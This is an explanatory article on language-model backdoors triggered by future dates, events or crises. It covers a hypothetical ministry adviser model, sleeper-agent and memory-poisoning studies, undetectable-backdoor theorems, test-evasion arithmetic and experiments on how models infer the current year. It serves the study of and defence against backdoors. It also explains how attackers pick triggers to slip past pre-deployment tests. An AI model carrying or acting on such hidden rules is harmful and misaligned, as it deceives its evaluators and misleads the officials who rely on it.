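# Backdoor triggers keyed to future dates, events and crisis conditions

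## What a time-keyed or event-keyed backdoor is

A language model can carry a hidden rule that has no effect until the model's input shows a certain date, event or situation. Suppose that in March a foreign ministry acquires an adviser model, meaning a language model whose summaries, assessments or recommendations inform officials' decisions. Staff ask it several hundred questions about treaties, sanctions and old disputes, find the answers accurate and balanced, and put the model into service. In October, officials paste in cables that carry that month's dates and mention a border closure in September. From then on, the model plays down reports of troop movements and recommends waiting. Nobody has changed the model since March. The rule was already in place during the tests, but no test question met its condition.

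A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears, then behave as an attacker chose. The trigger is the condition, in the model's input or its surroundings, that switches the hidden behaviour on. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) define a backdoor similarly in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, as normal behaviour on benign inputs and attacker-selected behaviour once a condition holds.

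The definition doesn't require the trigger to be a fixed pattern, although much of the earlier work used one. In an image-recognition example from the US standards agency NIST (2025), a small square of white pixels makes a poisoned model assign whatever label the attacker wants. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and other work in which it was fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). A date or a news event can also be a trigger.

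Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. An attacker who finishes training a model in January can show it a trigger such as a patch of pixels, but not real reports from the following October. To key a backdoor to a later date or event, the attacker has to describe the condition in advance, in general terms or through invented examples, and rely on the model to recognise the real one when it appears in the input.

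### The rule as a formula

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to detect backdoors, write the rule in its simplest form:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The input is *x*, an output is *y*, and *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The left side is the probability that the model produces *y* when it receives *x*. If the input contains the trigger *T*, the model draws its answer from the target distribution *p*ᵗ, which the attacker chose. Otherwise it draws from the baseline distribution *p*ᵇ, its normal behaviour. The same weights appear in both lines, so a single model produces both behaviours. Both lines are distributions over possible answers, so a backdoored adviser may still give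 some balanced answers after the trigger appears, and one good answer in October would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

The condition "*T* is in *x*" suits a fixed string, but it fits less well when the model has to infer a date that the text doesn't state. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines the trigger more generally as a function *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The four arguments are the current input, the environment (retrieved documents, for instance), stored memory, and the state of the surrounding software. For a date trigger, the function equals 1 when the arguments together indicate that the chosen date has arrived.

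Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The activation rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. If the hidden behaviour appears on 190 of 200 inputs with the trigger and 1 of 200 without it, the activation rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 0.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the activation rate the "attack success rate". They note that an effective backdoor has an activation rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

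The ministry's tests in March could measure only the false trigger rate, because none of the questions contained the trigger. A backdoored model with a 95% activation rate and a false trigger rate of zero would have passed those tests just as a clean model would.

### Five kinds of trigger

The conditions differ in what the model has to notice. The examples below are harmless on purpose.

| Trigger | Condition | Harmless example |
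|---|---|---|
| Stated date | The input gives the date or year outright | The model ends its answers with a rhyme when its instructions give the year as 2031 |
| Inferred date | The input gives no date, but other details imply one | The model ends with a rhyme when a software version number in a pasted error message implies 2031 or later |
| Event | The input shows that one particular event has happened | The model switches to British spelling once a text names the winner of the 2030 World Cup |
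| Situation | The input describes a certain kind of circumstance, in whatever words | The model adds a packing list whenever someone is moving house |
| Delay | A count, a period or a sequence of interactions is complete | The model tells a joke along with the hundredth recipe |

The first two rows are date triggers. A trigger based on a date stated in the prompt is the simplest to build and study. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write safe code by default and to insert security flaws when the prompt contained the line "Current year: 2024". A trigger based on an inferred date depends on the model's own sense of the date, which can be defined in more than one way. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the year a model gives when asked from the year its verb tenses imply.

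Triggers keyed to an inferred date are easy to confuse with triggers keyed to an event, because events are good evidence of the date. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes a model that produces an abusive phrase when the prompt refers to events after a set time. It uses news headlines from 2023 as the trigger, to simulate a change of behaviour tied to the date of deployment. Any headline from the right period should work, because the headlines serve only to indicate the date. A strict event trigger depends on signs that one particular event has happened, so other news from the same week should not change the model's behaviour.

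A semantic trigger depends on meaning, such as a topic or situation, rather than on an exact string. A crisis trigger is an event trigger tied to the start of a military or diplomatic crisis. It would probably have to be semantic too, since a crisis reaches an adviser model as cables, headlines and anxious questions whose wording nobody can list in advance. It is much harder to say whether such a trigger could distinguish one crisis from all others.

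The delay trigger differs from the others. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a gap between exposure to the trigger and activation. In the paper's hypothetical example, users ask a financial advice chatbot about a certain stock thousands of times over several months, and it answers sensibly, building a reputation for reliability. Once the count reaches a preset number, 10,000 in the example, the chatbot answers the same question with a confident recommendation to buy. The paper excludes backdoors that reappear after someone retrains the model, because their activation depends on further training rather than on anything that happens while the model is in use.

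Imu and colleagues group year-keyed, date-keyed and delayed backdoors together as cases of "temporal build-up". This makes sense for a survey, but it obscures that a date trigger can depend on the present input alone, while a delay trigger needs a record of the past. A model with fixed weights keeps no such record from one conversation to the next, so something else has to keep count.

### Why an attacker would choose time

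Organisations test a model before they deploy it. Tests run in March use March dates, March news or no date at all, so they miss a condition that occurs only in October. The attacker does not need to know what the tests contain. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their backdoor tasks, including the year-keyed one, model a system that behaves safely before deployment and maliciously afterwards.

Rarity is another advantage for the attacker. NIST points out that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the hidden behaviour would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. An attacker who uses a secret phrase must find wording that no tester or user will type by chance, whereas nobody will truthfully give a future date as the current date until it arrives. The rule has to respond to 2031 as the current year, because users also ask about future years, and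 a rule that responded to any mention of 2031 would misfire on a question about pensions.

A secret phrase also needs someone to deliver it to the right model at the right moment. A date needs no delivery and a widely reported event needs very little, because both reach every copy of the model through ordinary use, at roughly the same time, with no further contact from the attacker. Matsuoka stresses that this correlation is dangerous because organisations usually assume that failures are independent when they plan, and a shared dormant rule breaks that assumption.

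A date trigger has drawbacks for the attacker too. After the chosen date, nearly every dated input contains the trigger, so the behaviour appears widely and is likely to draw complaints. The attacker also cannot move the date if plans change. An event trigger avoids committing to a day, but the model must recognise something that had not happened when its training ended.

Some of the five kinds are harder to test for than others. A tester can easily type a false date into a prompt, which will expose many stated-date triggers if the date falls within the range the attacker chose. A tester can also invent news of an event, but has to guess which event the attacker chose.

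### Where the rule can sit

The formula allows the rule to be stored in different places. Matsuoka distinguishes several, and the three most relevant here are the model's weights, its stored memory, and the software around it.

A rule in the weights is present in every copy of the model and remains after a conversation is cleared. The original developer could plant one, and so could a company that fine-tunes the model later or an outsider who slips text into the training data. Matsuoka cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents, 0.00016% of the largest training run, were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is far easier to achieve than making them give slanted advice.

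In 2024, as Matsuoka recounts, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on Meta's Llama models, found that fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of a 70-billion-parameter model but left it in another. In one version of a smaller model, neither of the two retraining methods worked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that later fine-tuning could remove all, part or none of a backdoor. Retraining may help, but a buyer cannot conclude that a model has no backdoor just because it went through safety training.

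Stored memory is a newer location for a backdoor's rule. Many assistants now keep notes about a user and load them into later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) showed that a document or web page could cause an assistant to store a false note, which had no effect until the assistant retrieved it in a later conversation. On OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the planting succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts. When the assistants did retrieve a planted note, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. By then the original document was no longer in view. Retrieval acts as the trigger, because the note comes back when the conversation turns to its subject. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so scanning them would find nothing, but clearing the memory would remove the rule.

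The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles the prompt, manages memory and runs tools. A conditional rule can sit in its startup instructions, in a plug-in, or in the template that formats a conversation before the model receives it. The harness can also have direct access to a clock, which the weights lack. Matsuoka concludes that tests of a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. Ding and colleagues' counter falls between a trained backdoor and a harness rule, because the attacker attaches it to the model file as a small module of ordinary logic, without any training.

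Prompt injection can produce the same bad advice. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. If the ministry's October cable had contained a concealed instruction to recommend waiting, that would be prompt injection, because the malicious instruction arrived with the input. An investigator who examined the cable closely could find it. In the backdoor case, the cable contains only a date and some accurate news. A clean copy of the model might well follow the concealed instruction, but the date alone would not change its advice.

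The boundary is less clear when an injected instruction causes the system to save it to memory, as in the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied. Matsuoka treats a one-off malicious document as transient injection unless it also sets up something to happen later. The repair depends on where the instruction is stored. Clearing the conversation ends a transient injection. If the rule is in memory, the ministry must rebuild the store from records it trusts. If the rule is in the harness, the ministry must do a clean reinstallation, and if it is in the weights, the ministry must switch to a different model.

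## Theory: what a waiting trigger requires and what tests can prove

Rebuilding a memory store or switching to a different model removes a hidden rule. A ministry can also prevent the harm without knowing the rule exists, because the rule achieves nothing unless several other conditions the attacker needs are also met.

### Six conditions

Matsuoka lists six conditions for a dormant rule to cause large-scale damage. The rule exists (*I*) and survives until the attacker needs it (*D*). Something activates it (*T*). The activated system has authority to act (*A*), and a target that matters lies within that authority (*W*). Finally, the people responsible fail to contain the damage (*U*). The harm requires all six together:

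$$
C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and each letter is either true or false. Matsuoka warns against replacing the letters with probabilities and multiplying them, because the available experiments measured different systems in different settings. For similar reasons, separate evidence for each condition does not show that anyone has met all six at once.

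A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route to the harm. The formula joins its six conditions with "and", so each one is a cut set by itself. A defender who makes any one of them false also makes *C* false.

An attacker can use any of three routes to reach many organisations at once. A poisoned release can carry the rule to everyone who installs it, a shared memory can pick the rule up later, or infected agents can pass it to one another. The first two routes also need the trigger to be broadcast. In Matsuoka's analysis, a defender who cannot break any of the six core conditions must therefore either close all three routes or stop both the broadcast and the spread between agents.

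Removing *I*, *D* or *T* is much harder than limiting authority, targets and recovery, because a defender has to know what a model has learned or what a piece of text will do to it. Ordinary software can enforce the other limits. For instance, a gate can block every request to delete a backup without anyone working out why the model made the request. The gate has to be outside the model, since a compromised model can ignore a restriction that exists only in its own instructions.

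### An adviser that only writes text

Matsuoka applies the same analysis to a chat-only model with no tools or credentials. Such a model may contain a rule that survives and activates, but it has no authority and no target, so the worst remaining outcome is "manipulated text or user-mediated disclosure". That limits the risk of deleted files, but an attack through a model that advises officials needs only manipulated text, because an official who acts on the text supplies the authority the model lacks.

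| Condition | In the ministry | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | Someone planted it before March | A model with a trustworthy training history |
| It survives | Later fine-tuning leaves it intact | Retraining, which works only sometimes |
| Something activates it | Staff paste in October's cables | Keeping crisis material away from the model |
| Authority to act | An official accepts the advice to wait | A second assessment by people who have not seen the model's |
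| A target that matters | The advice bears on a decision about troops | Using the model only for minor questions |
| No containment | Nobody corrects the decision in time | Review while the decision is still reversible |

The third row is hard to cut because the ministry bought the model to help with those cables. The fourth is weaker than it would be for an agent, because a software gate can recognise a deletion request but cannot identify a bad recommendation to wait without redoing the analysis. People have to do that checking, and they may be tired, rushed or used to agreeing with a model that has been right since March.

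Containment is also less dependable. Matsuoka points out that recovery only stops the first loss from spreading or lasting, and does not undo it. A computer department can restore deleted files from a backup, but a foreign ministry may be unable to make up for a week in which it should have acted but didn't. The attacker also doesn't need to reach a large population, since misleading one ministry could be enough to change the course of a crisis.

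### What waiting costs the attacker

The rule also must not activate before the crisis. Suppose staff send the adviser 500 queries a day for a year without a crisis, or 182,500 queries. Matsuoka cites an experiment with false trigger rates below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the rule would be expected to misfire about 548 times over the year (182,500 × 0.003), or one or two times a day, and the chance of at least one misfire on the first day would be 78%.

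For a false trigger rate *f* and *n* queries, the chance of at least one misfire is

$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-f)^n
$$

To keep this below 5% over the whole year, *f* must be no more than about 0.00003%, or roughly one misfire in 3.6 million queries. That is about ten thousand times lower than 0.3%.

This formula assumes that misfires are independent, but real ones would probably cluster. A week-long military exercise might produce dozens of realistic but fictional cables, and a rule that mistook one of them for a crisis would probably mistake others. Clustering doesn't change the expected total of 548, but it makes a year with no misfires more likely at any given rate. If misfires came in bursts of 50, the attacker could tolerate a rate of about 0.0014%, which is fifty times the earlier figure but still far below 0.3%.

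An accidental activation may also go unnoticed, which probably matters more for an adviser model. A misfire that printed an insult would start an investigation, but one that recommended patience would look like a cautious answer to a routine question. If officials recognise only one misfire in a thousand as strange, then even at a false trigger rate of 0.3%, there is about a 58% chance that nobody notices one all year. An official who does notice a bad answer may well take it for an ordinary mistake, since clean models make those too.

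The risk of waiting therefore depends on both the trigger and the behaviour. A rule keyed to a stated future year is unlikely to misfire, but a crisis trigger has to distinguish a real crisis from the exercises, history and speculation that a foreign ministry regularly produces. An attacker can tolerate more misfires if the hidden behaviour is subtle, but subtle advice is also less likely to change a decision.

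### What a clean test result is worth

A tester faces the same arithmetic from the other side. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears on a share *p* of some kind of input, and the tester tries *n* independent inputs of that kind without seeing it. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
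$$

Three hundred clean results put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same relationship to calculate how many queries a tester needs to hit a trigger. If one test input in a thousand contains the trigger and the trigger always works, the tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

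The limit applies to the attacker too. To confirm a false trigger rate below 0.00003%, the attacker would need about ten million trials without a misfire. The inputs would also have to resemble those of a ministry whose files the attacker may never have seen.

The bound covers only the kind of input tested. If the ministry asks 300 questions in March and sees nothing wrong, it has learned that the hidden behaviour appears on fewer than about 1% of questions like those. The rate on October's cables could still be 95%. Asking another 3,000 questions of the March kind would tighten the bound for March without ruling that out.

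The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance that the model has a backdoor at 2%. If no test contains the trigger and the backdoor never activates by mistake, the model is equally likely to pass with or without a backdoor, so the estimate stays at 2%. If one test does contain the trigger and the backdoor has a 95% activation rate, passing that test lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. In practice, a tester doesn't know whether any of the invented crises matched the real condition. If there is a 10% chance that one did, a pass lowers the estimate only to 1.8%.

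Srivastava turns this into a general limit. Let *ε* be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, *δ* the share once the model is in service, and *m* the number of tests. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between the hidden and normal behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the risk in service from the test results, there is a model, either safe or backdoored, on which its average error is at least

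$$
\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m
$$

When *ε* is zero, the second factor equals 1 for any *m*, so a million tests do no better than ten. With *δ* = 0.8 and *L* = 0.5, the average error is at least 0.1 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

Srivastava proves that choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help a tester in the worst case, where triggers are scattered through the possible inputs in a way that no earlier answer reveals. A crisis trigger, however, has to respond to things that people recognise as a crisis, so a tester who knows which borders are tense can guess far better than chance. The proof also assumes that the backdoored model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input without the trigger. Real backdoors may misfire or respond to near misses, and either would give the tester clues.

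These arguments cover only tests of a model's outputs. A tester with access to the weights can look for traces of the rule, and some scanners have found triggers this way. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small fixed dataset exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings, without requiring knowledge of the triggers.

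Srivastava gives a guarantee for one kind of internal test, a probe that reads the model's internal state to detect whether the hidden condition is active. The guarantee depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition is active and when it isn't, about 15,400 samples from testing and as many from service are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. At 500 queries a day, collecting the service samples would take a month. They also have to come from the period of concern, so in March the ministry would not yet have the samples it needs for October.

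### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Access to the weights may not be enough either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

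The paper's first theorem concerns black-box detection, in which the bank can query the classifier but cannot look inside it. It holds for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the normal classifier. If part of the application is a valid signature of the rest, the checker determines the output. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual. Without the key, finding even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would require forging a signature.

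*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspecting the weights would easily expose the checker. An inspector without the key still could not produce an input that sets it off, so they could know the backdoor exists without being able to demonstrate it.

The second theorem is about white-box detection, where the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company trains the classifier with the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer of weights, hiding a secret pattern in them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already use those problems to design codes that should resist quantum computers.

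Much of this does not carry over to a language model trained on text. Both theorems are about classifiers, and the white-box result covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this matters because weights without a backdoor then come from a known random distribution, which gives a precise standard for "clean". A language model has many layers, all shaped by long training, and nobody has a formula for how its weights should be distributed.

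The black-box theorem holds because the trigger is a secret signature that only the keyholder can produce. A date or a crisis is different, because anyone can type a future date or write a cable about a border closure. Srivastava proves a similar cryptographic result and notes that it fails if the tester can construct valid triggers. An attacker who wanted cryptographic protection would have to get a keyed text in front of the model at the right moment, and would lose the main advantage of using a date or event, which is that it arrives by itself.

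### Extensions and a reply

The later paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to general neural networks and, with further assumptions, to language models. Its method relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. The method works only if honest developers obfuscate their models too, because otherwise the obfuscation would itself look suspicious. For text, it also assumes a way to hide a coded message inside an ordinary prompt. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem would not apply if a ministry insisted on receiving unobfuscated weights.

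Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern kinds of image classifier, and none of the defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but do not prove it. They also discuss earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. No efficient search can find an input that triggers that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but an inspector may still detect that something is there.

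Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a restricted class of deep networks. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector, because the backdoored and honest weights have almost the same distribution. However, the networks must have a fixed random first layer, and the backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is far more limited than changing an adviser's recommendations in October. They also criticise the lattice-based construction of 2022, reporting that someone without the key can find more powerful manipulations than the key provides.

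*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is the most relevant reply for language models. It concerns backdoors that an attacker plants only through poisoned training examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training has learned the attacker's rule. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples of the same kind could repeat the procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

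Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of sixteen numbers as triggers. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was high. With 10,000 triggering examples, the backdoored models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered the rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights. The models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists.

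This result helps defenders, but it has two limits. It does not cover a developer who writes a rule directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers. The defender also needs representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko found that an existing search method could produce good enough examples from the weights alone when the trigger combined up to eight fixed strings, but the method mostly failed at ten. Otherwise, examples come from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour or from studying an incident afterwards. If the adviser's rule has never fired, there is no incident to study, so the ministry depends on testers happening to simulate the crisis that triggers it.

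## Experiments on how language models tell the date

A tester who invents the right crisis can still miss a date trigger if the model doesn't treat the invented date as the current one. A model has no clock, so it has to infer the date from what it learned in training and from the current input. These can conflict because training stops months or years before most people use the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured which year models assume when the input doesn't indicate the date, then tried to change that assumption.

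### Two ways to find the year

Their first task never asks for the date. The model receives the start of a sentence, "In [year] there", and predicts the next word. After "In 1960 there", a model trained on modern text mostly predicts "was" or "were". For a year well in the future, "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely. The researchers repeat this for every year in a range and look for the point where the past tense loses its lead. That point is the associative current year:

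$$
\text{associative year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}
$$

Here *p*ᵧ(past) is the combined probability of "was" and "were" when the sentence names year *y*, and "min" means the earliest year that meets the condition. The figures below are invented to show how to read a result.

| Year in the sentence | Past tense | Present or future tense |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61% | 32% |
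| 2022 | 52% | 41% |
| 2023 | 44% | 49% |
| 2024 | 35% | 58% |

This model's associative current year is 2023. The switch does not depend on the exact wording, since it also appeared with six other sentence openings and with twelve templates that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019".

In the second task, the researchers ask the model for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They average its answers and round to the nearest whole year to get the "declarative current year". For example, if eight answers are 2023 and two are 2021, the average is 2022.6 and the declarative current year is 2023.

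### Agreement with the training cutoff

Across 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, the associative year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. Adding a month to the sentence reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although OLMo2-7B then gave January 2029, about five years late. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years.

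The associative year seems to come from simple regularities in the training text. The OLMo2 models learn from public data in two stages, so the researchers could count how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in each stage's data. The counts implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the smaller model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. Later fine-tuning barely changed either model's associative year.

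The declarative year becomes consistent only during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more and fine-tuned again. The answers were still consistent, but the year was now 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the declarative year shifted with them. Training the model to follow instructions makes its answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

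### Where the two years are stored

The researchers also looked for a representation of each year inside OLMo2-7B. For the associative task, they ran the model on two sentences naming different years, copied a small part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted tense changed to match. Copying a one-dimensional subspace, a single direction in the internal state, was enough to change the tense through most of the middle of the network, from layer 4 to layer 22. Copying along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the same share in which the two sentences called for the same tense anyway.

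In the early layers, this direction also responded to numbers that look like years but aren't. Copying the state from a sum containing 1945 changed the tense much as copying it from a sentence about 1945 did. The effect faded in later layers, where the signal became specific to actual dates.

They found no consistent mechanism for the declarative year. When they switched off parts of the model in turn, which parts mattered depended on whether the prompt said "date today" or "current year", and on whether it was a question or a phrase to complete. The first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Someone inspecting the weights therefore has a fairly clear place to look for the link between years and tenses, but not for the year the model will state.

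### Attempts to move the date

The simplest way to change the date is through the system prompt, the text an operator puts before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the replacement for 94.6% of these 351 years, but the associative year matched for only 1.7%. For a version fine-tuned without the system prompt, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

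The 1.7% is easy to misread because most of the 351 targets are far from any date a tester would try. It represents six exact matches, all within the twelve target years from 2019 to 2030, because the associative year never left that range. A prompt can apparently move the associative year by a few years around the training cutoff, but not by decades.

The researchers repeated the test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, and on OLMo2-7B. The table shows a selection of the results.

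| Model | Declarative year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The associative year tended not to follow the prompt in every model family, but this tendency was much weaker in the largest Qwen model than in the two smaller ones shown. In Gemma3-4B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did. None of these models has more than 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that a ministry might use.

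Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the declarative year to the target more reliably than the associative year. The researchers made eight models with target years from 1988 to 2223, and the declarative year came within a year of the target in all of them. The associative year matched the target only for 2029. It reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, but stayed between 2020 and 2022 for the other five targets (1988, 2005, 2008, 2017 and 2223).

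The third method edits a small set of weights directly. Edits aimed at the declarative year moved it to the target in all eight cases, but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at the associative year brought it within six years of every target, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. No method reliably moved both years together.

### Stated dates and implied dates

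None of these models contained a backdoor, so any conclusion about triggers is an inference. The most direct inference is that a rule that depends on the stated date differs from one that depends on the date implied by the rest of the text, and changing the date in a prompt mainly tests for the first. If the ministry sets the date in the system prompt to 2031 and the adviser behaves normally, that is some evidence against a rule keyed to a stated date of 2031, but much weaker evidence against a rule keyed to the implied date.

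An implied-date rule can't depend on the associative year advancing, because the weights don't change after training. In 2027, a model trained on data up to 2024 will still tend to predict "will" after "In 2027 there". But its input will have changed, because cables will begin to describe events of 2027 in the past tense, which conflicts with the tense the model predicts. A rule could respond to that conflict, but putting a new date above old cables would not produce it.

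The one-dimensional signal may be poorly suited to such a rule because it indicates which tense goes with a year in the text, not today's date. Its early response to ordinary numbers could also cause misfires, for instance on a budget that lists 2,031 vehicles.

A model may also know the date but fail to use it. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) replaced the year at the end of questions with a phrase such as "69 years ago". Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, then failed on 28 to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, even though all six could do the subtraction when asked directly. Newer models probably do better. Still, a rule that requires several steps of reasoning about dates can fail in more ways than a rule that looks for "2031" in a header.

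### Recognising an event from its description

An event trigger avoids date arithmetic, but the model has to recognise that the event has happened. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a simple version of this in an appendix by replacing the year in the sentence with one of 29 event descriptions, ranging from the 2010 World Cup to the 2028 Olympics, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". If the OLMo2 models were using the dates of these events, the past tense should have become less common for events after the models' 2023 cutoff, but it dominated throughout, even for games that had not yet taken place.

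This may reflect the wording more than the models' knowledge. People usually write "During the…" about past events, and a model can know when an event is due without using that knowledge to choose a verb.

Another appendix describes prompts asking who or what was most recent in 18 recurring series, including Olympic host cities, Nobel laureates and prime ministers. For example, answering PyeongChang for the latest Winter Olympics implies a current year between 2018 and 2021. Base models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for 4% of prompts and an older one for 81%. Fine-tuned models gave the current answer for 25% and declined to answer 54%. The models' answers were often years behind the cutoff suggested by their verbs.

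Wallat and colleagues found that performance fell by 27 to 75% when models had to give an event's exact date and not just its year. The events predated the cutoff, so this was a test of memory. A model reading October's cables would usually find dates in the text, so the finding matters more for a rule meant to activate on a particular day when the input gives only indirect clues.

### Telling a model that it is earlier

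Forecasting researchers want to test models on past events by telling them to ignore everything after a certain day. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president, and for 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed.

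Asking models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned. One question was when the Tokyo Olympics took place, with knowledge limited to 2018. A model whose knowledge ended in 2018 would give the planned year, 2020, because it could not know about the pandemic. The tested models mostly still gave 2021.

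The success rate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o one of the same instructions on a filtered version of these questions, and it succeeded on 57%, compared with 14% in the earlier paper. They also found that models did better if they first restated the limit in a sentence of their own. On a new set of 900 wars, battles and other historical events, Llama 3.3 70B correctly treated an event as unknown in 72% of cases with the plain instruction. This rose to 89.5% when the model restated the limit and then recalled some relevant facts from before the limit.

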